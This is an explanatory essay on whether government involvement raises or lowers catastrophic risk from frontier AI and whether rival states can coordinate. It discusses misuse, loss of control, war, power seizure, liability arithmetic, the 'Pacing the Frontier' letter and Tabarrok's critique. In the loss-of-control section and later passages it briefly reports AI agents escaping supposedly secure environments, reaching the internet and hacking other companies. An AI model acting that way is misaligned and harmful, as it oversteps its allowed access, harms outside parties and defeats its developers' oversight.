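# Do governments raise or lower catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and can states coordinate to reduce it?

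## What the question asks and how to compare answers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose system can write software, answer questions about biology and carry out a chain of tasks, whereas older AI did a single job, such as ranking search results. Private firms in two countries build most of these systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, reported that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91% of all these models. The United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%.

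Governments strongly influence what happens next, and this raises two related questions. The first is whether their involvement makes a catastrophe from frontier AI more or less likely. The second is whether rival states, above all the United States and China, could agree on limits and keep to them.

Lawmakers need a more precise definition of frontier AI than "most capable", so they often use a compute threshold, which is based on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In California, a model counts as frontier if its training, including later fine-tuning, uses more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Compute thresholds are an imperfect stand-in for capability. Developers can now improve a model by using more computing power each time it answers, which a training threshold does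 not count, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest edition of an assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. These thresholds also stay fixed as frontier models advance.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or worse. Legal definitions include much smaller harms. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) counts a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. An earlier draft that California State Assembly staff analysed set the threshold at 100 people, so the number is a drafting choice. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reports that the cult Aum Shinrikyo's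 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. A similar attack with a frontier model's help could meet California's threshold on injuries alone, but it would still be far below mass death. At the other extreme, the paper describes existential risks, which are catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. A government may be good at preventing the smaller disasters while doing nothing about the larger ones, or even making them more likely.

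### Four routes to catastrophe

The most familiar route is misuse, in which a person or group deliberately uses AI to kill on a large scale, for instance with a biological weapon. AI that can coach a novice through expert laboratory work increases the number of people able to try. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because the companies could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice develop such a weapon. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the size of this danger among the matters on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

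Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or reverse. It would require systems capable of undermining human control, a tendency to do so, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing. Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet cause loss of control. That judgement looks weaker now. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic have since reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies.

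War between states is an older danger that AI could make worse. Hendrycks and colleagues describe militaries that feel pressure to hand weapons and cyber operations to automated systems, so that an accident escalates before any human can intervene. They also retell an episode from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine, out of radio contact and under depth charges, both consented to launch a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be aboard and persuaded the captain not to launch. An automated system that reacts faster than people can think would leave no time for this kind of intervention.

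Finally, a small group in a government, army or company could use AI to seize power and keep it, so the state may as easily cause this danger as protect against it. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and informers who could refuse an order, and AI that could do their work would weaken that check. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that censorship and mass surveillance could make a concentration of power irreversible. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture".

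An AI race is competition in which each side moves faster or less carefully because it fears the other will get ahead. It is better to think of a race as a cause that can contribute to all four routes than as a separate source of risk, which is how Hendrycks and colleagues treat it. Hurried companies skip tests and guard their models badly, and hurried armies automate too soon.

### What governments do

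"Government involvement" covers four kinds of activity that have little in common. Regulation means setting rules for the companies that build or sell frontier AI, and here it includes informal pressure. For example, OpenAI limited the first preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted capability assessments, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). When a government buys AI for its ministries and armed forces, or pays to build models and data centres, it becomes a customer or an owner with its own interest in moving quickly. Governments compete when they subsidise their national companies to stay ahead of other states, or try to keep chips and know-how from a rival. They coordinate when they agree on common standards, exchange warnings or accept mutual limits.

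A single measure can fall under more than one of these. A defence ministry that buys only from companies with tested safeguards is both buying and regulating. A government also doesn't always act as one body. A regulator may ask a company for a delay while the armed forces are asking it to deliver. An overall verdict on "government" is therefore not very informative, because someone can consistently favour strict rules at home and oppose a state-run AI project.

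### Compared with what?

Even for one activity, we can only tell whether a government increases or reduces risk by comparing it with a specific alternative. Bengio and colleagues define a new AI model's marginal risk as the amount its release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. Similarly, the effect of a government act is the risk with the act minus the risk under whatever would have happened otherwise.

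One possible baseline is no government involvement at all. Companies alone would then decide how much risk to take, and they would have too little reason to pay for safety because much of the harm would fall on other people, which economists call an externality. Comparing against this baseline helps in judging whether states raise or lower risk on balance. But no one can actually choose it, because AI companies are already subject to tort, contract and criminal law, and a great power is unlikely to keep its army from using AI.

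Legislators usually face a narrower choice between today's level of government involvement and more of it. The baseline for that choice includes what companies already do voluntarily. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of stronger models. A law that requires what companies already do adds only the assurance that they will not stop, which may matter a great deal under commercial pressure. We can't infer the effect of adding rules from the effect of government in general, because existing rules may do much good and the next one may do harm.

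Debates about national security often compare one government with another, on the argument that if one state holds back, a different state will lead. The choice is then between leadership by Washington and leadership by Beijing. A state project to build a frontier system looks like a new reason to race and a new concentration of power if the alternative is that no state has one, but its supporters can call it a defence if the alternative is that only the rival has one. Two people may agree on every fact about the project and still reach opposite verdicts because they have different alternatives in mind.

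### A rule that slows the leader

Suppose the leading country requires its companies to test their models longer before using or releasing them. The rule makes an accident at home less likely. But it also slows those companies down, so a less careful rival may take the lead. Bengio and colleagues write that governments may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow domestic AI if they think other countries are not adopting comparable ones. Researchers have modelled this problem formally, but simple arithmetic is enough to show the tradeoff.

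Let *p* be the chance that the rival ends up leading, *a* the chance of a catastrophic accident if the home country leads, and *b* the chance if the rival does. The overall risk is (1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × *b*. The numbers below are invented.

| Case | Rival leads (*p*) | Accident if home country leads (*a*) | Accident if rival leads (*b*) | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20% | 10% | 20% | 12% |
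| Rule, rival gains some ground | 35% | 6% | 20% | 10.9% |
| Rule, rival gains much ground | 50% | 6% | 20% | 13% |

With these figures, the rule reduces risk as long as the rival's chance of leading stays below about 43%. But if the rival were only as careless as the home companies were before the rule (*b* = 10%), the rule would reduce risk unless it made the rival certain to lead. An opponent of the rule therefore has to show that it slows domestic companies, that the slowdown changes who leads, and that the rival is a good deal more dangerous.

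Some rules avoid the trade-off. A duty to protect models against theft makes misuse harder and keeps the rival from catching up by stealing them, so it may cut the domestic risk without giving up the lead. The calculation is also crude because it counts only accidents, and only those caused by the leading country. A country under pressure in second place can also cause an accident, and a close race may be more dangerous than a lopsided one, whoever is ahead.

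### Weighing effects across the routes

The same government action can lower catastrophic risk by one route and raise it by another. One example is a ban on publishing the most capable models' weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who downloads them run and alter a model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI judges that once the weights are public, the developer has almost no means of preventing misuse, because others can retrain the model for malicious purposes. A ban would therefore reduce misuse, but it would also keep the strongest systems in fewer hands, which makes a seizure of power somewhat easier.

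Counting the routes an act improves is not enough to judge it, because an act that improves matters on three routes and worsens them on the fourth may still be bad if the fourth change is large or the harm permanent. The overall effect is the sum, across all routes, of the change in probability multiplied by how bad the outcome would be. People who accept the same description of a policy can disagree about that sum because one most fears a terrorist with a pathogen and another most fears a president with an obedient army.

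No AI catastrophe on this scale has happened, so estimates of these probabilities have to rest on indirect evidence, such as laboratory tests, earlier technologies and formal models. That alone is reason to be suspicious of a claim that governments "clearly" raise or lower the risk. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable, but his statement gives no probability. Both assessments say this uncertainty leaves governments with an evidence dilemma: those that act early may choose useless or harmful measures, and those that wait for proof may act too late.

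### Why the two questions depend on each other

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), Bengio complained that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and then say they are locked in a race. Governments can give the same excuse. If governments add risk mainly by competing with each other, the value of any one government's domestic actions depends on whether that competition can be limited.

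In the invented example, if both countries adopt the testing rule, it cuts the accident risk by the same proportion in each, and neither gains ground, the chance of an accident falls to 6% if the home country leads and 12% if the rival does. The overall risk falls to 7.2%, lower than in any of the cases where one country acts alone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes the general point, without figures, that rapid international action on shared standards could help avoid a race to the bottom between companies and between countries. Coordination also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues mention long negotiations, less national sovereignty and less room for countries to try out different rules. An agreement with a foreign government may also do little to reassure someone who mainly fears a seizure of power by their own.

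The gain also depends on whether the rival does what it promised. Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is complying. (The UN panel uses "AI verification" differently, to mean testing whether an AI system works as intended.) If the rival signs the agreement but secretly skips the tests, the home country has slowed its own companies while the rival takes the same risks as before and gains ground. That puts the home country back in the table's second or third row instead of at 7.2%, and it may not find out which row until the rival has taken the lead.

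## The argument that only governments can reduce the risk

The case for government involvement begins with what AI companies have reason to do when nobody compels them. Laid out in full, it has five premises:

1. A developer bears only a small part of the harm that a catastrophe would do.
2. A company that slows down alone loses ground to competitors that carry on.
3. Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, cannot reach harm larger than a company's assets.
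4. Only states can bind all developers.
5. States would use that power to lower the risk.

If the first four premises are true, companies left to themselves will take too much risk and only states could stop them, but it doesn't follow that states would. A government that can hold every developer back can also push them all to go faster, and if it does, the same four premises become reasons to fear it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fifth premise.

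### What a safeguard is worth, and to whom

In a hypothetical example, a safeguard cuts the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage point. It is worth $100 billion to the world (0.001 × $100 trillion). But a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so the safeguard is worth only about $1 billion to the company. It is worth $25 billion to a government whose country would bear a quarter of the harm.

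| Who decides | Largest loss they count | Value of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The world as a whole | $100 trillion | $100 billion |
| A government whose country bears a quarter of the harm | $25 trillion | $25 billion |
| A company worth $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| A start-up worth $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 million |

If the safeguard costs $10 billion, the company will not buy it, but the government has reason to require it. If it costs $50 billion, neither will want it, although it would be worth twice that to the world. The government still undervalues the safeguard because three quarters of the harm falls on foreigners.

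Even the company's $1 billion valuation of the safeguard depends on liability working perfectly, so that victims can prove who harmed them and seize every asset. Nobody could sue after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts. Economists call a defendant who can't pay in full "judgment-proof". Compulsory insurance would add the insurer's assets to the company's, but no insurer could pay $100 trillion either. Courts could instead award extra damages after small accidents that could easily have been huge. But for the company to value the safeguard at the full $100 billion, the safeguard would also have to cut by almost 10 percentage points the chance that a lawsuit bankrupts the company. A reduction that large is plausible only for dangers preceded by many warnings.

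Liability works better for smaller disasters. Under California's law, a property loss of just over $1 billion counts as catastrophic, and a trillion-dollar company could pay for that hundreds of times over. For harms of that size, the threat of a lawsuit can, in principle, give a large developer the right incentive, so the third premise holds only for the most extreme harms. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as wanting regulation on top of product liability, "not either alone", and agrees with him.

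One objection to the first premise is that the people who run AI companies would die in an extinction like everyone else, so they have more to lose than their shares. This is true, but each of them weighs a few lives against a very large private gain, and may believe that a competitor would build the system anyway.

The benefits of AI also fall mostly on other people. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. No company would collect more than a fraction of the value of those cures. A company that ignores both the harms and the benefits to other people may spend too little on safeguards without moving too fast overall. The externality is therefore a better argument for requiring safeguards than for slowing down.

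### "Pacing the Frontier"

Some people inside the companies support the second premise, about competition. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the July break-ins by its escaped models, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to help countries work together on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories feared that automated AI development, in which AI systems design and train their successors, could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

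The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Support among staff varied by company. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces an early tally in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz also notes that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was absent.

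The signatories did not ask any company to pause or slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories also left open what the tools should be and who would decide to use them, which made it easier for people who disagree to sign. One OpenAI employee who signed wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", while another was "not in favor of stopping". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought the wording far too soft for the danger.

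All this is good evidence that insiders believe they cannot slow down alone. But they have a motive to believe this, since it excuses them for carrying on.

*The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), from the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, collected the criticisms. The most common was that the signatories wanted the government to stop work they could stop themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the standard reply, that each lab does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone hold back. Someone in that position can sincerely ask for a rule without obeying it in advance, as a fisherman may vote for a catch limit and fish hard until it passes. The criticism is fairer when applied to steps that need no rule. The AI Daily Brief points out that founders and chief scientists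 could have proposed a date or a first draft of criteria. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

Other critics saw an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies turn the rules meant for them to their own advantage. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, called it outrageous for the two leading labs to seek limits on the whole sector. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a similar charge against Amodei's September 2026 essay, which proposed independent evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Karpf argued that all these proposals benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require everyone to do the testing Anthropic already does.

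A rule that suits Anthropic can still be a good one, but the company's support is weak evidence for it. Legislators should also consider measures that AI companies don't propose, such as the tougher enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission that Karpf favours. The charge fits OpenAI less well. Willison notes that OpenAI also signed a letter that summer defending models with openly published weights, which make it easier for newcomers to compete.

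The last main criticism was that the signatories were naive about China, which might carry on while American companies held back. The signatories had asked for an international effort, so this criticism applies mainly to a slowdown by the United States alone. But they gave no reason in their statement to expect China to join, and by mid-September China was calling the pacing proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

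### How far companies have restrained themselves

Companies do sometimes hold back. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July incident forced the company to pause its own model training, Axios reports. Anthropic held back more deliberately. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

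Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model to improve the model's alignment (how well its goals match what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

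Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares, which had been listed for less than two weeks, rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's trading, after an essay that also covered many other subjects, can't show how investors would react to a year's delay.

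Anthropic's six-week delay may do little to postpone dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use whatever the company learns in that time. The group wants a much longer, international slowdown, and its estimate comes from its own forecasting model, which Lifland thinks slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate also doesn't measure safety, the delay's main purpose. Six weeks of work on security and alignment could make the next model safer even if it arrives almost as soon.

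Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on stronger models. In the same essay, he proposes a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. So Anthropic would accept a wait four to six times as long if its competitors had to wait too, which roughly measures how much competition limits what it will do alone. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks. The legal wait would postpone it by about two months.

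Amodei also believes that a careful company can lead others to adopt its safety practices, in what he calls a "race to the top". Recruits who choose Anthropic for a safety practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. But he concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The method is also better suited to practices that help a company recruit than to a long delay, which a competitor can exploit instead of copying.

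### Agreements between companies

If one company can't sustain a long delay alone, the companies could agree to slow down together. In a September 2026 letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who led the writing of three state AI safety laws urged companies to do so. The lawmakers wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development are "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe.

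American antitrust law makes it hard for AI companies to coordinate on their own. It generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, because such agreements usually harm customers. Amodei acknowledged in the September essay that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". On 18 September, two weeks after the lawmakers' letter, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

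The suit's claims are allegations, and public statements in favour of slowing down are far from a signed agreement. But if public statements alone can get a company sued, its lawyers will be wary of anything more specific. An antitrust waiver has its own risk, because an agreement to delay models could also protect the companies' profits. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes a critic who accuses the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

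The legal obstacle slightly weakens the fourth premise. Companies cannot coordinate partly because the state forbids it, so the state might achieve something by allowing them to coordinate instead of giving them orders.

Permitting companies to make a voluntary pact would not be enough, because it would bind only those that join, and a company that stays out gains more the longer the others wait. Members could also leave. Anthropic has voluntarily given outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them. Evaluators who earn a fraction of what Anthropic's staff earn may also hope for a job there. A law could stop the company from revoking the evaluators' access, though it could not remove this conflict of interest.

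No single state can bind all developers. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Whether the US government could do enough alone depends on how much extra time safety requires. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is already longer than the lead he estimates, though he also wants export controls to hold China back. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China.

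### Whether states would use the power to lower the risk

The fifth premise is easier to defend as a comparison, because the government then only has to decide more wisely than the companies would without it. Lifland defends a government power to block dangerous models this way, admitting "many huge problems" with it but preferring it to trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

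In the worked example, the safeguard is worth $25 billion to the government and $1 billion to the company. Even if ministers ignored 96% of the harm to their own country because they were thinking about the next election, they would still value the safeguard as highly as the company does.

But a government that values safety may not know how to achieve it. It may require a useless safeguard or block the wrong model. Nolan describes two months in the summer of 2026 when the Trump administration restricted and selectively released frontier models "with few rules or transparency". This shows that a state can hold back a leading developer, but not that it can judge when to do so. The AI Daily Brief calls it naive to expect careful technical deliberation from the people who actually make AI policy in Washington, and warns that they would not give up that power once they had it. *The Depth-Psychology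 of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that the White House pushed back when Amodei called for a slowdown that September.

The example also includes only losses, but a government has reasons to want stronger AI soon, such as economic growth before an election or a military advantage over a rival. If ministers care more about these benefits than about the risk, they will use their power over developers to speed up AI development.

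## The argument that government incentives raise the risk

*AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok 2024) argues that the ordinary incentives of government push ministers to speed up AI, even if they are neither foolish nor corrupt. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog Maximum Progress, published the essay in April 2024 in response to people who feared AI and wanted the state to control it. He accepts that AI companies have poor incentives too, since their work has large externalities and competition may make progress too fast. But he argues that we also need a reason to expect governments to improve matters, and he finds it hard to think of one.

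Tabarrok describes a government as thousands of people who each look after their own interests and have short time horizons. An AI catastrophe would do most of its harm outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so he expects officials to ignore the risk, as he says they have ignored public debt and climate change. States also compete violently, so they want whatever gives their armed forces an advantage. At home, policy favours small, organised groups at the expense of everyone else.

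He concludes that governments will pursue the dangerous uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, predictive policing and propaganda, while rules written for lobbies hold back the useful ones. He thinks government control would probably slow AI as a whole, but that the worst uses would advance faster than the rest, much as states built nuclear arsenals while they stifled nuclear power.

One of his examples is a Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Blumenthal read out Sam Altman's warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Other senators asked about royalties for local news media and the country singer Garth Brooks.

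### If only part of the argument holds

Short horizons alone would lead governments to ignore the risk that companies create, but not to add to it. A bias towards organised groups would by itself lead to costly rules that protect copyright holders and drivers' unions. Tabarrok considers such rules less dangerous than killer robots, though they would reduce the benefits of AI. His claim that governments raise catastrophic risk therefore rests mainly on military competition, which gives states a reason to build dangerous systems that no company would build for its ordinary customers.

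Yet military competition is weak evidence about whether to regulate companies. In a reply to Tabarrok, David Mathers pointed out that regulating companies and funding military AI are separate choices. A state can leave OpenAI alone and spend lavishly on military AI, or do the opposite. Mathers added that rules that slow commercial AI will also slow military AI, whatever the government intends, because companies do the basic science. This seems right, since companies still make nearly all notable models, but it would no longer hold if a state began to build its own frontier models.

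Another commenter asked Tabarrok's critics and supporters how the absence of regulation would keep governments from working on AI. Governments already know about AI and will not stay out of it, so anyone who fears that the state would do a bad job of building it needs a law that forbids the state from trying. The choice is between kinds of government involvement, and Tabarrok's premises are a much better argument against a military AI project than against a requirement to test models.

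### Short horizons and disaster spending

Natural disasters offer a way to test whether elections discourage foresight, because a government can spend money before or after a disaster. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with county records of federal spending and disaster damage. For each county, they added up relief spending (mostly direct payments, for instance to farmers who had lost crops) and preparedness spending (such as flood defences and contingency planning) over the three years before each election, then estimated how the vote share of the president's party changed with each kind. They controlled for lasting differences between counties, the national mood each year, the damage done and the party's previous result.

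Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on disaster preparedness. Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, and across the country an extra vote cost about $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending on votes was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though each $1 prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

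Some of the study's tests count against short memories as the explanation, so it supports Tabarrok less strongly than it first appears to. If voters cared mostly about the recent past, spending in the year before an election should have influenced their votes more than earlier spending, but it did not. Preparedness projects that began and finished within one presidential term did no better with voters than other projects. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it was collective, such as debris removal. Safer AI, like a levee, is a collective good, so the result is still discouraging, but giving politicians longer terms would not obviously help.

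Later election studies also find little reward for prevention. Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found that French towns' prevention plans significantly reduced the damage that disasters did to municipal budgets, but that voters did not reward mayors for them. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* examines California's temporary ban on insurers dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfire. It reports that the ban had no overall effect on support for incumbents, but produced a modest gain where insurers had previously caused little disruption.

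Voters may still want prevention and not know who provided it. In 2021, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, asked 2,932 Americans which kind of disaster spending the government should put first, and 69% chose prevention while 20% chose relief. A second survey in 2023, after the pandemic had faded from the news, gave similar results. The researchers also asked people to imagine a governor running for re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters. The governor gained 3.3 times as much support from spending on prevention as from spending on relief.

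Hypothetical votes have no consequences, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ones. Voters had approved 82% of 11 state referendums devoted to disaster prevention, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. Eleven referendums are too few to prove that prevention is especially popular, but they are evidence against a general aversion to it.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because people in the survey knew what the governor had done, whereas voters in a real election rarely hear about a flood that didn't happen. Politicians may also misread voters. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically believe that the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. The premise about short horizons therefore holds only in a weaker form, which is that officials have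 little to gain from prevention that nobody notices.

A shocking event can make people notice a risk, though perhaps not for long. Healy and Malhotra report that in late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters ranked hurricane protection as the top concern. The two questions differed, so the actual drop may be somewhat smaller. If attention to AI follows the same pattern, the alarm over the escaped models of July 2026 could fade before legislators finish a bill. Voters and officials can also learn from past floods because floods recur, but nobody has yet lived through an AI catastrophe.

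### Whether companies look further ahead

A commenter told Tabarrok that if governments can't handle the risk because they think only of their own borders and terms of office, it seems odd to leave it to firms that think only of the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that firms are better at taking account of the future because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. A farmer about to retire has no reason to exhaust the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm, but a politician about to retire has no such asset to sell.

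However, the farmer is a poor model for an AI company, because exhausted soil lowers the value of the farmer's own property, while an AI company's share price does not reflect most of the harm that a catastrophe would do to others. Tabarrok concedes that firms' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, but asks whether we can rely on governments to correct them.

Seth Herd, another commenter, thought that officials' selfishness might even help, because they might change their minds once they understood that their own children and grandchildren could die. But officials, like company leaders, can believe that a rival will build the system anyway.

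Governments have sometimes acted against distant or global harms, even when companies profited from them. A commenter writing as tlevin reminded Tabarrok of the bans on leaded petrol and on CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer. The CFC ban in particular is hard to reconcile with the prediction that governments will ignore harms beyond their borders. But no army thought it needed CFCs to avoid losing a war, so the ban is weaker evidence of how governments will treat a technology they want for their own defence.

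### Competition and caution

How officials understand the problem affects which of their incentives matter most. Karnofsky (2023), in *How major governments can help with the most important century*, distinguishes a "competition" frame from a "caution" frame. In the competition frame, what matters most is who develops powerful AI first, because that country or company will make the decisions that follow. In the caution frame, a hurried race could leave everyone worse off, either because AI systems defeat humanity or because people rush to grab power and entrench their own values.

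People who think in terms of competition want their side to move as fast as possible and often favour confrontation abroad, while those who think in terms of caution want to slow down, share warnings and build trust with rivals. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who has directed large grants to AI safety, sees some merit in both frames. But he worries that governments and companies lean far too heavily towards competition, and he expects that frame to be overrated by default.

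Because of this, Karnofsky was nervous in 2023 about most ways governments could get involved. He advised them to avoid premature action, including research to make AI more capable, and to hire people who understood the worst risks. He also wanted them to fund alignment research, help companies protect their models from theft, and gather intelligence on AI in other countries. Such intelligence is useful under either frame, since a government that knows its rival is far behind has less reason to panic.

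Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that since 2022 many policymakers have embraced a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that removing safety rules will bring security through dominance in AI. Each government fears that China or the United States will dominate, so it drops whatever might slow its own companies. If this is right, rivalry raises the risk by leading governments to regulate too little. Tabarrok and Abiri largely agree about the motive, but Abiri concludes that the rules should be stronger.

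### Capture and rules that outlive their purpose

Tabarrok links safety rules to the harm he fears by arguing that campaigners may win the law they want and then lose control of it. Regulatory capture happens because a group that stands to gain or lose a great deal from a rule puts more effort into shaping it than the public, whose members each lose only a little. That group may be the regulated companies or an unrelated lobby that finds the rule useful.

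Tabarrok's main example is the National Environmental Policy Act, the law behind environmental reviews of American construction projects. The environmental movement of the 1970s won it despite the government's usual incentives, and the law still has great influence. But Tabarrok says it now obstructs the move away from fossil fuels, because it has exemptions for oil and gas but none for solar or wind farms. He thinks AI safety campaigners should not expect to do much better, especially since many of them want AI models to require permits similar to those for buildings.

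One environmental law that went wrong can't show how often this happens. The commenter tlevin cited the Clean Air Act as a counterexample and said that Tabarrok would have to show that failures were either more common than successes or more relevant to AI. Another commenter, Mjreard, observed that the people who won German funding for solar research in the early 2000s did a lot of good even though the country's energy policy as a whole was bad. They could choose only whether to add a good measure to that policy, not whether the policy existed.

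Some people who want AI regulation also fear capture. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Tabarrok's readers that capture had at times seemed the most likely outcome and had made him question whether his work was helping. He feared a "selective pause" that would exempt the big companies that most needed to stop. He still favoured targeted rules because he thought the world was even more likely to end badly without them. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that rules strict enough to satisfy the most worried people might cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments turned out to be worse than companies at aligning AI.

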